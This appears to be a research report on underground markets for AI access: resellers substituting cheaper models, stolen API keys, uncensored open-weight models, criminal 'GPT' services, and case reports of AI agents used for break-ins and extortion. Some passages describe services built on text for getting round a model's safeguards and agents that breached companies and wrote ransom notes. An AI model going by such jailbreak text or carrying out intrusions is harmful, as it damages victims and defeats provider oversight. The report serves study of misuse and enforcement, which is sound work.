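Many buyers have no criminal purpose. According to Willison's summary, some collect data for copying models, while others want cheap tokens or a way around regional limits. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 187 research papers that had used unofficial resellers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the researchers worked in places with restricted access, such as China.

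Some buyers may not know they are breaking the developer's rules. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, points out that many of the shops have professional-looking websites. These buyers would resemble booter customers who think booters are legal.

Nobody has measured how many buyers use the access for crime. Developers can't easily identify those who do, because their requests come through the same accounts as other buyers' requests. If a developer bans a pooled account, it cuts off any researchers who use it as well as the fraudsters.

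### Do buyers get the model they pay for?

A relay's customer can't see which model produced an answer, so a dishonest operator can substitute a cheaper one. To find services to test for this, Zhang and colleagues searched the code behind papers from two 2024 conferences for requests sent to unofficial addresses, then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 services and tested three popular ones in late 2025. They checked eight models at each, for a total of 24 combinations of service and model.

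In their main test, the researchers sent a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers looked most like those of a model other than the advertised one. When the researchers tried the method on six services they had set up themselves, three of which supplied the advertised model, it was correct 96% of the time.

However, the 46% is not a rate of fraud. In six of the 11 cases, the answers matched a cheaper or weaker model. For example, one service charged 9% more than the official price for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In the other five, the answers matched a larger, newer or different version from the same developer, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer ordered, so at least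 some of these cases may be errors in the test or in the reseller's setup.

The test may also have misidentified the substitute. At two services, it matched the model offered as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model. But the model scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 in a difficult mathematics contest, and one as small as GLM-4-9B should have done much worse. The services may still have used something other than the official GPT-5, but it probably wasn't GLM-4-9B.

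Scores on a medical exam are clearer evidence that customers were getting poor service. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84% when the researchers used it directly but about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the first test had identified the resellers' model as the correct one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money.

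A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers more sellers. It tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The researchers asked the relays and the developers' own APIs questions that the real models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong. Answers differed significantly from the official API's for at least one model at seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price, and at two of the ten that didn't. With so few relays, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the two groups about 7% of the time.

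Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Six relays gave different answers from the official model in both rounds, but the verdict changed for seven of the 35 relay-model pairs they retested, so a single test does not reliably predict what a relay will deliver later. The sample probably also leaves out the shadiest sellers, since nearly all the relays had to have an English website and accept cards or PayPal.

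The same study found a less obvious way to overcharge. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the developer's own API did for an identical request, and the researchers confirmed that one of them charged for the extra tokens. If a relay offers an 80% discount but bills a 1,000-token request as 5,200 tokens, the customer pays slightly more than the official price (0.2 × 5,200 = 1,040). *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) also found substituted models and departures from advertised prices among ten commercial services.

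BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* reports far less cheating. BazaarLink found some sign of substitution at 10 of 171 resellers' addresses, and repeated signs at only 2 of the 149 it could judge by a stricter rule. However, it isn't neutral, because it sells AI access itself, and it ran fewer than four tests per address on average. Three services picked for their popularity among researchers can't represent the whole market either, so although substitution clearly happens, nobody yet knows how often.

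### Software for repackaging free access

Developers often let people use a model for free on a website or in an app. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied software that turns this free use into an API for other programs. They searched GitHub, used an AI coding tool to trace how each candidate program handled requests, and checked the results by hand. They found 513 of these projects, drawing on 64 AI services.

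Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could obtain, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved in this trade, such as automated use or account sharing. Fifty restricted passing the service on to others, though some of these banned only commercial resale.

Of the projects, 93% dated from 2026, including 91 from September. This probably exaggerates the growth, because a search in November 2026 could not find older projects that their owners or GitHub had already deleted. Many projects are also short-lived. Of the 199 that the researchers could follow for three months after the month of their creation, 110 received no further changes.

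A few projects get most of the attention. Ten of the 513 have 89% of all the stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, while the median project has one. If those ten were removed, copies of the code would often survive, because 90 of the projects share parts of their development history with at least one other. Hou and colleagues reported all 513 projects to GitHub.

The study counts programs and does not measure sales. A program may serve only the person running it, or thousands of people if it is popular. The developers' complaints suggest that at least some of the use is commercial. In April 2026 the maintainer of one project objected that people were registering accounts in bulk with the AI company DeepSeek and using his software to serve others.

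### Stolen access and its bills

A stolen key can be worth far more than a free trial, because the thief can spend as much as the victim's account allows. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports findings by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant, which dealt with several such thefts in 2026 at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day on some victims' accounts, and the largest bills reached $1 million.

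Google found that the groups that break into companies to steal access to AI models are different from the groups that sell it. The sellers run what Google calls LLM mixers, which pool stolen access and sell subscriptions. One mixer charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100–250 for a similar legitimate subscription. A thief who supplied it made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left one victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The mixer would need more than 16,000 subscribers to take in that much in a month, so the theft probably cost the victim far more than it earned the criminals.

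Google argues that at such a low price the mixer could make a profit only with stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove this, because a seller could also use free credits, substitute cheaper models or rely on subscribers who hardly use the service. The fact that a thief supplied the mixer is better evidence. The mixer has also announced several outages, which probably happened because victims noticed the charges and cancelled their keys.

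Stolen access comes from many scattered sources. Kirk's company, Okta, examined data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The data included thousands of working logins for technology and AI companies, and dozens of working keys. Criminals also look for AI servers that their owners have left open to the internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) found exposed servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models, on 4,465 separate networks. The ten largest networks accounted for 42% of the observations, so a few hosting companies could shrink this supply considerably but not end it.

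These figures should be read with some caution because most come from companies that sell protection against the thefts they describe, such as Okta, which sells login security. Investigators also hear most about the worst cases, and the same case can appear in several reports. For example, Kirk mentions a bill of nearly $1 million that may well be the one Google described.

Counts of activity can also make an operation seem larger than it is. Pillar Security, another security company, recorded 35,000 sessions in an investigation it called Operation Bizarre Bazaar and connected them with one resale marketplace. The mixer's supplier made over 14 times that many requests in one working day.

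### Do many shops depend on a few wholesalers?

In the booter trade, ten suppliers received nearly all the orders that the seized sites passed on. If AI resellers also depended on a few wholesalers, closing one wholesaler would interrupt many resellers at once. There are some hints of such dependence, but no proof so far.

Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified, 11 ran on the same open-source relay program or a related one. Services that share software may still have different suppliers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17, so company records can't show who owns those services.

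The medical exam results are a better hint. Gemini-2.5-flash scored about the same through all three resellers, and its answers agreed with the official model's in 49.57% to 49.65% of cases. Three unrelated businesses would be unlikely to degrade a model to almost exactly the same extent by chance. They may have bought from the same wholesaler, or they may equally have used relay software with the same default settings.

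Researchers can detect a shared supplier more directly through the prompt cache, where a developer stores its work on earlier requests. When a new request begins with the same long text as an earlier one, the developer can save money by reusing that work, and it reports the reuse on the bill for the new request. Developers normally keep a separate cache for each account. If a researcher sends a new, random text through shop A and then through shop B, and B's bill shows reuse, both requests probably reached the developer through the same account.

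Sun and colleagues used a test of this kind to study relays. In all five open-source programs, customers of the same relay shared a cache when the relay used one account with the developer. They also found sharing between OpenRouter customers for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested. Cache sharing is also a privacy problem, because one customer can learn that another has sent a particular text. *CacheTracer*, by Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to resellers and looks for hidden dependencies between them. If two shops share a cache, that would be strong evidence that they use the same account, though not that they have the same owner. Finding no shared cache would prove little, because a wholesaler can serve two shops through different accounts.

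The strongest evidence of concentration is at the start of the supply chain. More than half of the freeloading projects used at least one of four products: the web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. The legitimate companies that own these products can refuse service without first finding a wholesaler.

### Pooled accounts for copying models

Some customers want a model's answers as training material. A company can train its own model on many of another model's answers, a technique called distillation, and so copy some of that model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. In February 2026 Anthropic reported finding large pools of fraudulent accounts that collected its models' answers for this purpose.

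A copier needs many accounts, a way to spread requests among them and replacements for any that the developer closes, much as a reseller does. A reseller could therefore serve copiers alongside ordinary customers, whose varied requests would help disguise the copiers' requests. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which draws on a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, lists distillation among the middlemen's activities. Anthropic's report supports the view that people run large account pools as an organised business, but it doesn't establish how much of the resale trade depends on copying. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors who copy its models.

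### What a ban costs a reseller

Whether account bans hurt a reseller depends on what a new account costs and how much the banned one earned. Kirk describes a seller that pooled accounts, each with $100 of free cloud credit, and had nearly 900 active users. He puts discounts in this trade at up to 70–90%. The example below assumes an 80% discount, so the reseller sells each account's $100 of credit for $20. It also assumes that customers use $10 of credit per account per day, which earns the reseller $2.

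| Days before the account closes | Revenue | Profit if a new account costs $5 | Profit if a new account costs $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | −$3 | −$13 |
| 2 | $4 | −$1 | −$11 |
| 5 | $10 | $5 | −$5 |
| 10 (credit used up) | $20 | $15 | $5 |

If an account costs $5, the reseller breaks even after two and a half days. If the developer takes five days to notice, bans reduce the reseller's profit but don't eliminate it. At $15 an account, the same bans would put the reseller out of business. Faster detection and more expensive accounts therefore reinforce each other.

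The reseller can respond by using up each account faster. If he sends $50 of requests through it on the first day, he earns $10 and has made a profit before the ban comes. His profit depends on how much use the developer allows before the ban, rather than on how many days the account lasts. A low spending limit on new accounts could therefore be more effective than a quick ban, though it would also inconvenience honest new users.

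This kind of reseller constantly has to replace accounts as their credit runs out, even if none are banned. If each of 900 users consumed $1 of credit a day, the seller would empty nine $100 accounts daily. If each account were banned with half its credit left, he would need 18. Bans therefore only make him go through accounts faster, whereas banning a gold farmers' banker also removes stored earnings.

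Some sellers offer whole accounts instead of API access. If the seller promises to replace any account that the developer bans, a ban costs the seller money but only interrupts the buyer's access. A seller who charges $30 a month and pays $5 for each account can supply up to six accounts a month, or one every five days, before losing money. However, the buyer still has to rely on the seller to keep the promise. By the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing their study, four of the 17 services they examined had closed.

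New accounts seem to be cheap. Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts in a month to sign up for free trials at one AI video company, from 251 internet addresses, though it doesn't report how many succeeded. When Anthropic began checking identity documents, resellers paid people in poor countries a few dollars for photographs and used fake documents, according to the blogger aritang. If so, the checks raised the price of an account by only a few dollars. In the example, an increase from $5 to $8 would move the break-even point from two and a half days to four. That would matter only if bans usually come on the third day.

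Changing the price or the free offer affects every account at once. If the cloud company cut its free credit from $100 to $20, each account could earn at most $4 and would still cost $5. The reseller would lose his margin once his existing credits ran out, which would happen within ten days in this example, and the company wouldn't need to identify any fraudulent accounts. Honest customers would also lose most of their free credit.

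A reseller who can't find enough accounts may substitute a cheaper model without telling customers instead of closing. Bans could therefore lower the quality of resold access before they reduce the quantity. Studies so far have not compared substitution before and after a round of bans.

### Did enforcement create this structure?

Demand and pricing explain why the trade exists better than bans do. High prices and regional limits drive customers to resellers, who can sell below the official price by using free credits, flat-rate subscriptions and stolen keys. Resellers could make money this way even if developers never banned anyone.

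Pooling also has ordinary causes. The relay programs pool accounts by default because it is simpler, and OpenRouter, which has no need to hide, does it too. Developers' limits can also make it unavoidable. Anthropic allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces, which keep customers' caches apart, so a relay with one organisation and more than 100 customers has to make some of them share a workspace. Among the freeloading programs, only 19% of the routes to a model chose or rotated between accounts. That figure should have been higher if the programs had been designed mainly to evade bans and usage limits.

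Enforcement has probably changed how resellers obtain accounts. Identity checks seem to have created work for people who supply faces and documents, and mixers have to keep buying keys from thieves because old ones are cancelled. Government pressure on ransomware franchises likewise changed where they recruited.

Regional limits complicate the distinction because they are a form of enforcement that also creates demand. When a developer refuses customers in China, some come back through a relay, and the developer can no longer tell who they are. A developer could measure this by introducing identity checks in some countries several months before others. It could then compare how quickly pooled accounts reappeared in each country and whether resellers raised their prices.

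## Studies of open-weight models and AI services sold to criminals

Anyone who resells access to a hosted model depends on the company that runs it, even if the access passes through many relays and accounts. Criminals who download an open-weight model can run it without a provider that could monitor them or close their accounts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that releasing a dangerous model with open weights creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

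### What the user still needs

The user has to download the model file, usually from Hugging Face, where developers share models. The site hosted more than 700,000 language models by June 2024.

A criminal who runs an open-weight model himself needs a computer that can handle it. A small model such as Mistral-7B will run on a good home computer, but the most capable open-weight models need several expensive server chips, which most people would have to rent. Renting makes him depend on a company again. That company knows how he pays and may know who he is, though it doesn't normally look at what the model writes.

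Finally, a criminal who wants to use an open-weight model needs the skill to set it up and get useful work out of it. If he lacks that skill, he can pay for a criminal AI service that someone else has set up. But he then depends on the seller instead of an AI provider, and police can seize the seller's servers or its customer list can leak.

### What the first sellers offered

*Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of these services. The researchers collected 13,353 listings, dated November 2022 to October 2023, from nine underground markets and forums. They filtered the listings with GPT-4, checked the results by hand, and found only 25 that advertised an AI service for crime. These came from 11 sellers and covered 14 services.

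The researchers obtained nine of the services, seven by paying and two as free samples. Three other sellers, including WormGPT's, took payment and delivered nothing. To find out which model each service used, the researchers read its code, watched its network traffic or compared its answers with those of known models.

| Service | Price | What it used | Working in March 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT and MakerGPT | 10 forum credits each | Text for getting around a public model's rules | Yes |
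| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Yes |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | No, its website closed |
| EscapeGPT | $65 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | No, its website closed |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | No, OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | No, OpenAI retired the model |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | No, OpenAI retired the model |
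| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | A version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 | Yes |

Six of the seven services that ran a model of their own choice relied on OpenAI, and three of those stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024. FreedomGPT survived, and it used an open-weight model, which nobody could have retired in that way. This illustrates what a seller gains from an open-weight model, although it is only one case and XXXGPT also survived while using a hosted model.

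Advertisements lasted much longer than the services. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still online but only four of the nine services worked, so a count of listings would have shown almost no decline.

Lin and colleagues probably overstate WormGPT's revenue, which they put at $28,325 in less than two months, from 84 payments to two cryptocurrency wallets. They value the 0.241 bitcoin received at $26,783 and the 2.41 ether at $1,542. That implies a price of about $111,000 per bitcoin, but bitcoin traded at roughly $25,000–30,000 that summer. The two dollar figures look like the prices of one whole bitcoin and one whole ether. The coins received were worth about $10,000–12,000, or $120–140 a payment, which is much closer to WormGPT's advertised price of €109 a month.

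The products weren't very good either. The researchers asked the nine services for programs that would exploit two known vulnerabilities. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked. The 83 people surveyed recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before such models existed. Price didn't reliably indicate quality. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, did better than BadGPT, which cost $120 a month.

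### What has changed since 2023

WormGPT's creator closed it in August 2023. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), unrelated sellers now use the name for products that share no code with the original. Many of these products simply pass the customer's requests to a commercial model such as Grok or an open-weight one such as Mixtral. This is the reverse of a ransomware group rebranding, because the name has stayed the same while the people have changed. Closing one seller therefore does little to damage the name's reputation, and the number of "WormGPTs" is a poor guide to how many businesses there are.

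Rapid7 gives a mixed account of whether sellers moved from hosted models to open-weight ones as providers improved their monitoring. Some expensive services claim to run their own models so that they depend less on the big providers, but FraudGPT moved in the opposite direction and became a front for legitimate companies' models. At the cheap end of the market, criminals often use free tools or stolen accounts instead of buying a special service. Rapid7 gives no counts, so its report can't show how common each arrangement is.

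The models have changed far more than the shops. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A skilled criminal could therefore get much more from a freely available model than the sellers of 2023 offered, without having to deal with a seller.

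### Finding 11,598 models without safeguards

Lin also led a study of the models that such services could use. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face for "uncensored" models, meaning models without effective safeguards against harmful requests. Testing every model on the site would have taken far too long, so they used what developers had written about the models.

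The researchers collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored". A model's page often lists the earlier model it came from and the data its developer trained it on, and the researchers used this information to draw a family tree. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, then trained a program to classify the others from their descriptions and relatives. The program was right about 99% of the time on labelled models it had not trained on. It classified 11,598 of the 17,104 as uncensored.

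A third of these models were also on at least one of five other sites, mainly OpenCSG and ModelScope, so removing a model from Hugging Face would often leave copies elsewhere. The researchers also looked for products that used the models.

| Where they looked | What they found | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Websites offering uncensored AI | 52 sites | Erotic role-play (37 sites); 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code |
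| GitHub | 229 programs | Mostly harmless; 14 were for sexual role-play or stories and none were for hacking |
| Three criminal forums | 32 listings naming 61 models | Erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking |

Twenty of the 32 forum listings promoted a product. In the other 12, experienced users explained for free how to run a model at home instead of paying for something like WormGPT.

### Do these counts measure criminal use?

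The figure of 11,598 exaggerates even the number of models. About three-quarters are compressed copies of other models, which people make to run on cheaper hardware, and that leaves roughly 2,950. If volunteers made twice as many compressed copies next year, the count would rise sharply without any change in crime.

Many of the models never had safeguards to remove. The most popular, with nearly 20 million downloads, is the plain version of Mistral-7B, which its developer released without safeguards. The top ten models account for about 47% of the downloads, and nine of them are general-purpose models or coding assistants.

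The two groups are also not sharply separated. When the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to a sample of models, the uncensored ones answered 69% of them and the ordinary ones answered 23%.

Developers described only 413 of the models, or 3.6%, as tools for offensive security, and companies also use such tools legally to test their own defences. Sexual content was much more common. Most of it is probably legal, but some may involve serious crime. One website in the study, Muah.AI, reportedly offered role-play prompts connected with child sexual abuse.

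Only 61 of the 11,598 models, about 0.5%, appeared in the 32 forum listings, so the number of uploaded models is far too high as a measure of criminal use. The number of listings is surely too low, because the search could find only people who named their model in public.

Sellers' descriptions are unreliable too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* repeats reports that EscapeGPT ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model, but the tests in *Malla* identified the underlying model as GPT-3.5. A better method would be to take a sample of investigated crimes and record which model each offender used. Even that would overrepresent hosted models, because their providers keep records.

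### A leaked service with 200 paying customers

Leaked source code provides better evidence about one seller, which claimed to offer an AI without restrictions. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University in St Petersburg examined the code. *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* ("Ordinary language models are sold on the darknet as 'hacker AI'"; Открытые системы, 2026) describes their findings.

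More than 4,000 people had registered with the service, but only about 200 had paid. It used an ordinary open-weight model from Mistral and based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. The operator had instructed the model to pretend that it had no limits. The advertisements also promised viruses that change their own code and automatic scanning of computers for ways in, but neither feature existed.

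The study found that such services cost $60–700. If all 4,000 registered users had paid a price in that range, the service's income would be $240,000–2.8 million. With 200 paying customers, it would be $12,000–140,000. An estimate based on registrations would therefore be 20 times too high, before allowing for customers who paid and then found the product useless.

Fraud of this kind can drive better sellers out of the market. Suppose a genuine service is worth $100 a month to a buyer, but half the sellers are frauds and he can't tell which. He should pay no more than $50. An honest seller who spends $60 a month per customer on computing power can't stay in business at that price, but a fraud with a cheap model and some invented features can. As honest sellers leave, the share of frauds rises and buyers offer even less. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for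 a bad used car.

The market for criminal AI services fits this description fairly well. Rapid7 regards many of the smaller brands as short-lived names for public models, and some as scams. But the process has limits. Some of the services in *Malla* received consistently good reviews, and customers who pay monthly can cancel after the first month. Game cheat shops show that sellers in a disreputable trade can build trust, though most of these shops can operate legally.

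A shrinking market for criminal AI services wouldn't necessarily mean less crime with AI. Some disappointed buyers will give up, which helps potential victims. British police set up fake booters in the hope that distrust would have this effect, and swindlers in the AI market create the same distrust without public spending. But the buyers most likely to give up are beginners, who were probably the least dangerous. Others can follow the free advice on the forums or go back to hosted models and stolen accounts.

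### How this differs from a franchise

Unlike the operator of a ransomware franchise such as LockBit, the developer of an open-weight model takes no share of the profits of criminals who use it, has no contact with them and doesn't have to keep a server running for them. The developer usually won't know that a crime happened.

Downloading an open-weight model removes most of what made LockBit vulnerable. Police can't stop existing users by seizing the developer's servers, and they won't find a list of criminal customers there. The developer also takes no cut of the money that police could trace. In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's theoretical model, sharing secrets exposes criminal partners to one another. A criminal who downloads an AI model shares no such secrets, so he gains a tool without adding a person who could betray him.

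He also gets much less than an affiliate does. The model can help him write code or messages, but it doesn't give him a known brand, a leak site or a way to collect ransoms. The rest of his supply chain is still open to enforcement.

Leaked malware such as Zeus is a closer comparison, because others can build on it without its author's help. But leaked code becomes outdated unless criminals maintain it, while companies keep publishing better open-weight models. Few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, so new ones come from a small number of sources, even though copies of existing models are widely scattered. If these companies stopped publishing, criminals would keep the models they had but fall further behind the newest ones each year.

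### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The gap in capability between open-weight and hosted models limits what providers can achieve by banning criminals. Even if providers could identify and ban every criminal, those criminals could switch to the best open-weight model, which would give them roughly the capabilities that hosted models offered some months earlier.

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail frontier models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar result in October 2026 for the research organisation Epoch AI. Positive Technologies and ITMO give a wider range of 5 to 13 months. The gap in general ability seems smaller. Epoch AI puts it at four months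 on average since January 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found in December that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

The security research group Lyptus Research measured the hacking tasks that AI models could complete by how long a human expert would need for them. Its results can be used to convert a lag in months into a difference in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of these tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind the leading models. Open-weight models could therefore handle tasks about half as long. At the same rate of progress, a four-month gap would mean tasks 61% as long, and a 13-month gap would mean tasks 21% as long. If progress speeds up, the same gap in months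 represents a larger difference in ability.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The best models now solve 93–100% of the tasks in one popular cyber test and 91–97% in another, so these tests no longer separate strong models well and may make the gap look too small. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the general gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But private testers often reach open-weight models through other companies' servers, which may run them badly and make the gap look too large. All of this is consistent with a gap of four months to a year in cyber tasks.

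AISI argues that the gap is valuable because defenders can use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before criminals have equally capable models without safeguards. Defenders seem to be doing so. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks that more people have been working on fixes since a wave of serious vulnerabilities became public in October, though the specialists who respond to attacks are overstretched.

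Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware crew can.

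For many crimes, the gap between open-weight models and the best hosted models hardly matters. A fraudster who wants a convincing email in Portuguese doesn't need the best model available, and an open-weight model from two years ago may be good enough. Banning him from hosted models makes his work somewhat less convenient. If a criminal wants a model to carry out a long break-in mostly by itself, a ban could delay him by several months, and it could do so again with each new generation of models for as long as the gap lasts.

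## Case reports of crime carried out with AI by individuals and small groups

Conti budgeted for 81 people in one part of its business, and LockBit signed up nearly 200 affiliates, because breaking into organisations takes a lot of skilled work. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task with little supervision, can now do some of that work. This may give criminals a reason, apart from police pressure, to drop partners. If a model can write the software, look for victims and read the stolen files, an operation might shrink to one person or a small crew that buys little from anyone else.

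Most of the detailed cases come from companies that sell AI models and look for misuse among their own customers.

### Two cases from 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data for extortion. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. He threatened to publish their files rather than encrypting them. Claude searched for vulnerable organisations, helped him break in, sorted the stolen data, worked out how much each victim could pay and wrote the ransom notes. Several people would have shared these jobs in a franchise.

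He still chose his general methods himself and needed a way to receive and spend Bitcoin. He may also have bought access to some victims. Anthropic's simulated reconstruction of his instructions mentions "supplied access details", but this is weak evidence because it is a simulation. Anthropic's analysts found him through ad hoc threat hunting, meaning they searched for misuse rather than waiting for an automatic alert.

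OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Jacob Klein, who heads that team, said one person with AI agents could now do what might have taken a team. The case supports this for the break-ins. It is weaker evidence that one person can profit from them, because Anthropic reported ransom demands of roughly $75,000 to $500,000 but did not report any payments. In late 2025, Coveware's clients paid in 19% of cases where criminals had only stolen data. At that rate, about three of the 17 victims in this case would have paid.

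The same report describes a seller in Britain who had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. He seemed unable to write or fix the difficult parts of the software without Claude. He sold his products outright for $400 to $1,200, which makes him a toolmaker rather than the operator of a franchise, although Anthropic calls his business ransomware-as-a-service. His customers still had to break into organisations and collect the ransoms. Anthropic banned his account but doesn't explain how it found him.

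AI removed the need for partners in the extortion case. In the other case, it enabled a new supplier to sell ransomware to people who couldn't or didn't want to write it themselves.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a lone French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into the systems of at least 14. He also built a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement in tens of millions of stolen records.

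Other cases involved several people Anthropic suspects are affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They used their own tools and methods, so they look more like separate crews sharing a name than like LockBit's affiliates. A crew that can do all its own technical work may still want to use a well-known name to frighten victims.

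The best outside evidence is a Reuters story, carried in Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge scanned the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, a free program for running teams of AI agents, and found about two dozen that criminals were using. He could watch them work. The busiest of these criminals, a Chinese-speaking hacker, had sent agents against more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks, and the agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Reuters identified victims from the hacker's records, and several confirmed a breach or said they were investigating one. Reuters couldn't establish how much data he took.

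| Case | Work that AI did | What still came from people or suppliers | How investigators found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacktivist | Built tools, looked for weaknesses and checked the results | Choice of targets, stolen AI access, databases that others had leaked | On Anthropic's systems; first clue not stated |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Much of the break-ins and data theft | Extortion, sales channels, stolen logins | On Anthropic's systems; first clue not stated |
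| Russian-speaking data thief who turned to AI companies | Searched for ways in and tested them on about 30 companies in four days | Choice of targets, stolen AI access, paid services for opening fake accounts | On Anthropic's systems; first clue not stated |
| Chinese-speaking hacker | Nearly all of the break-ins | Choice of targets, a short set of instructions, free software, about $5,000 of AI use | A researcher scanned for exposed copies of the software |

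In a fifth case, an agent stole the AI access. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes a tool that takes over AI models left open to the internet and uses them to plan further break-ins. Its operators allowed it up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The security company Symantec discovered the tool when the operators sent their instructions to a decoy. The decoy never carried them out, so the case shows what the operators wanted the tool to do but not how well it works.

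### Which partners the agents replaced

Fagerland's figures give some idea of how much labour an agent can save. Successful break-ins typically took 23 hours, so 100 of them took about 2,300 hours, or three weeks of full-time work for 19 people. At Conti's average pay of about $1,800 a month, that work would have cost roughly $24,000, almost five times the $5,000 the hacker spent on AI. The comparison is rough, because people might have needed more or less time, and the $5,000 also paid for attempts on more than 1,000 sites where the agents hadn't succeeded.

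A saving of $19,000 is small next to the median ransom of $150,000 that Coveware reported for the second quarter of 2026. The hacker probably gained more from not having to find and trust 19 competent people. An agent can't demand a share or testify against him. But agents leave records, and Fagerland could watch this hacker's agents because the hacker had left his copy of the program exposed. A criminal who replaces partners with agents therefore lowers the risk that someone will testify against him but adds the risk that the agents' records will incriminate him. A ransomware operator takes a similar risk when he keeps his affiliates' records on a server.

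Anthropic found that people using AI agents still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. It also notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so more automation doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

AI has reduced these criminals' need for hired programmers and hackers, but they still depend on suppliers, now including suppliers of AI. The hacktivist ran his campaign for a month entirely on AI keys stolen from other customers. The Russian-speaking thief paid a service to solve anti-bot puzzles, as sellers of fake accounts do. Anthropic also describes brokers who buy stolen AI access and pass it on to resellers.

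### Why providers mostly see individuals

Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month, including propaganda campaigns. These cases are too few to show how common AI-assisted crime is, and a company's report may be longer the next year only because the company hired more investigators.

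A provider also can't see what people do with a competitor's model or with an open-weight model they run themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that criminals and propagandists often combine AI with other tools and may use different models at different stages. Each provider may then see only part of an operation.

Case reports from AI providers can understate the size of criminal groups, because a provider sees individual accounts rather than groups. Suppose that 100 criminals work alone and another 200 are affiliates of ransomware franchises, that each uses one AI account, and that the provider catches 5% of them. It will catch five people who work alone and ten affiliates. If nothing in the affiliates' accounts mentions a franchise, all 15 will seem to work alone, although ten of them have partners.

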